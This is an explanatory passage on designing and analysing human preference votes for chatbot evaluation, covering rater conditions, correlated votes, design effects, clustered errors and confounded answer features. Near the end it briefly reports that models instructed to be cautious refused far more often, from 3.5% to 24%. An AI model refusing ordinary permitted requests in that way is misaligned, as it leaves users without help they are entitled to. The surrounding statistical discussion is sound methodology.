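Raters need knowledge or time to check facts, and paid raters may have little of either. Hosking and colleagues paid 60 pence for checking a pair of answers for errors, and the median pay was over £13 an hour. Their typical rater therefore spent less than three minutes looking for as many as ten kinds of problem in two answers. They paid 30 pence a pair for overall quality scores, which implies less than a minute and a half per pair.

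More time, better pay and a list of reliable sources should help raters find errors, but their votes may then be a worse guide to what ordinary users will choose. Instructions have a similar effect, because telling raters to look for mistakes partly determines how much mistakes will count. When Hosking and colleagues asked people to look for specific errors before giving an overall score, those errors were more closely related to the score.

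Ratings also depend on whether the rater wrote the prompt. Someone who asked for a birthday message knows the recipient and can tell which draft suits them, while another rater has to guess. In March 2026, Arena restricted voting on generated videos to the person who wrote the prompt. However, people often ask a chatbot about things they don't know, which makes it hard for them to judge whether the answer is right.

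Arena also has a separate leaderboard for expert-level prompts, which make up 5.5% of the total, and finds that they separate the models more sharply. The people who write these prompts probably know more about the subject than the average visitor, but Arena selects the prompts by their content and doesn't test the voters' knowledge.

Even similar people can have very different preferences. In *Does Reasoning Improve Psychological Depth in Large Language Models?* (2026), seven undergraduates in English and psychology compared 60 pairs of short stories without knowing which models had written them. One story in each pair came from a model trained to reason before answering, and the other from a model without that training. One student chose the reasoning model's story 36.7% of the time, and another 80%. Seven different students could easily have produced a different overall result.

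The team should recruit raters who resemble the product's users and report results for the main groups separately. This requires many raters in each group, and paid raters may still differ from people who use a chatbot at work.

Finally, a vote on one answer may not predict how satisfied someone will be after a month. *Relying on the Unreliable* includes a game in which people answered 50 questions with a chatbot's help and learned after each one whether they were right to rely on it. In the first 20 questions, the chatbot was confidently wrong five times for one group and needlessly hesitant five times for another. Its wording was reliable for both groups in the last 30 questions, but the first group scored 86% on them, compared with 98% for the second. A confident model could therefore win a vote on its first answer but serve its users worse over time.

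Letting people use each model for several weeks would measure this more directly, but it would cost far more per judgment, and raters would have time to learn each model's style, which would weaken the blinding. Arena's mid-conversation comparisons are a cheaper compromise. They include earlier messages and tend to involve longer and harder prompts, but each vote still covers only one reply.

### Why votes from the same rater are not independent

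The usual confidence interval treats votes as independent, but votes from the same rater or on the same prompt are often correlated. A rater who likes plain prose will prefer it in most pairs, so their twentieth vote adds less information than a first vote from someone new. If the baseline misunderstood a question, ten raters who see that answer will probably all reject it, and their ten votes are mostly evidence about one mistake.

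In the story comparison, GPT-5 won 60% of 140 votes against the older GPT-4o, but those votes came from seven students who all judged the same 20 pairs. Treating the votes as independent would give a 95% interval of about 52% to 68%. The researchers used a model that allowed for differences between students and between pairs, which widened the interval to 43.4% to 77.5%. Because that interval includes 50%, the result doesn't show that readers prefer GPT-5's stories.

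A team can estimate this loss of precision before collecting any votes. *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation* (2026) uses a standard formula for the design effect, the factor by which clustering increases the variance:

design effect = 1 + (average votes per rater − 1) × intraclass correlation

The intraclass correlation measures how alike one rater's votes are. It ranges from 0, when they are no more alike than votes from different people, to 1, when each rater always votes the same way. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) notes that nobody has directly measured it among the people whose votes train chatbots, but the story study gives a rough idea of its size. On the log-odds scale, the typical variance was 0.38 between students and 0.28 between pairs, and a logistic model has a built-in random variance of 3.29. The correlation between one student's votes was therefore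 about 0.38 / (0.38 + 0.28 + 3.29), or 0.10.

The table applies this value to the original 60% win rate from 400 votes, with one vote per prompt.

| Raters | Votes from each | Design effect | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 400 | 1 | 1.0 | 55.2% to 64.8% |
| 100 | 4 | 1.3 | 54.5% to 65.5% |
| 20 | 20 | 2.9 | 51.8% to 68.2% |
| 4 | 100 | 10.9 | 44.1% to 75.9% |

With four raters, the 400 votes carry only about as much information as 37 independent votes. Even the last interval is probably too narrow, because four people are too few for a good estimate of how much raters differ.

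Once the votes are in, the team can calculate a clustered standard error instead of assuming a correlation. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) gives the formula for test questions that come in groups, and it works the same way for votes:

clustered variance = ordinary variance + (sum of the products of deviations) / *n*²

A vote's deviation is its score, 1 for a win or 0 for a loss, minus the overall win rate. The sum adds up the products of the deviations for every ordered pair of different votes from the same rater. If a rater votes for one model unusually often, most of these products are positive and the variance grows.

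Suppose 20 raters cast 20 votes each. Ten choose the fine-tuned model 16 times each, and the other ten choose it 8 times each, which gives the same 240 wins. Each rater in the first group adds 12 to the sum and each in the second adds 10.4, for a total of 224. The ordinary variance is 0.0006 and the extra term is 224 / 400² = 0.0014, so the standard error is √0.0020, or 4.5 percentage points instead of 2.5. The interval runs from 51% to 69%.

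Resampling raters gives a similar answer without a formula. The team draws 20 raters at random from its 20, allowing repeats, and keeps all the votes of each rater drawn. It calculates the win rate, repeats the process a few thousand times and takes the range containing the middle 95% of the results. This range is wider than one from resampling individual votes because the share of raters who favour the fine-tuned model varies from draw to draw.

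If several raters judge each prompt, the team also has to account for variation between prompts. It can resample raters and prompts separately in each round, which tends to make the confidence interval slightly too wide, or fit a model with a term for each rater and each prompt, as in the story study.

Sun, Huang and colleagues resampled individual comparisons rather than users, although their 2,038 votes came from 779 users. With an average of 2.6 votes per user and a correlation of 0.10 between votes from the same user, their intervals should be about 8% wider. The correction would be larger if a few users cast many of the votes.

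Resampling by rater doesn't correct for a tendency that all raters share. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* makes this point about temporary states that change how people vote. If a third of votes come from tired raters, and tiredness makes them 9 percentage points more likely to choose the longer answer, the longer answer's win rate rises by 3 points, even if the votes are completely independent.

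### When these features occur together

Long answers tend to have more lists, and cheerful answers tend to have more emoji. A regression can only separate the effects of two such features by using pairs in which one answer has more of one feature but less of the other, such as a longer answer with fewer lists, and there may be very few of these pairs.

Suppose the longer answer also has more lists in 380 of 400 pairs, and wins 60% of those 380. In the other 20 pairs, one answer is longer and the other has more lists. This example ignores any difference between the models. If the longer answer wins 12 of the 20 pairs, the regression attributes the whole effect to length. If four of the 400 votes change so that it wins only 8 of the 20, the regression attributes the whole effect to lists instead.

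The regression may attribute to length an effect that lists have on raters' votes. This hardly affects the adjusted win rate of a model whose long answers also have many lists, because the combined effect of length and lists is the same either way. But if the fine-tuned model writes long answers without lists, the adjustment will remove votes that the model never gained from its length.

Sun, Huang and colleagues show how much a feature's estimated effect can change when other features are included in the regression. They measured nine features of each report and of the work behind it, then estimated each feature's effect on the odds of winning, first with that feature alone and then with all nine together. Both versions also controlled for which models were competing. An odds ratio above 1 means that more of the feature was associated with winning more often.

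| Feature | Odds ratio on its own | Odds ratio with all nine |
|---|---|---|
| Longer running time | 1.83 | 1.59 |
| More figures | 1.51 | 1.68 |
| More tables | 1.68 | 1.58 |
| More model turns | 1.51 | 0.99 |
| More words | 1.28 | 0.81 |
| More pages | 1.31 | 0.73 |

Considered separately, all nine features seemed to help. In the full regression, the estimates for words and pages fell below 1, though both intervals included 1. Words and pages measure nearly the same thing, and longer reports usually have more figures and tables, so the regression had little information to separate their effects. These estimates therefore don't show that users were indifferent to length.

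Arena's coefficients shifted in the same way. The gap between very positive and neutral tone was 0.088 when the regression contained only emoji and tone, but 0.054 once it also contained length and formatting. Some of the apparent preference for cheerfulness may have been a preference for longer or better-formatted answers. Adding more features can't resolve this, because each new one may take over part of the effect of another feature or of real quality.

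To separate the effects of length and lists, the team could prepare each answer in four versions, long and short, with and without lists, and assign them to raters at random. Length and lists would then vary independently, and the team could estimate each effect from all of the votes.

Writing the four versions without changing anything else is difficult. When Hosking and colleagues told models to be cautious, the share of refusals rose from 3.5% to 24%. Their instructions to use simpler language also made the answers seem less assertive.
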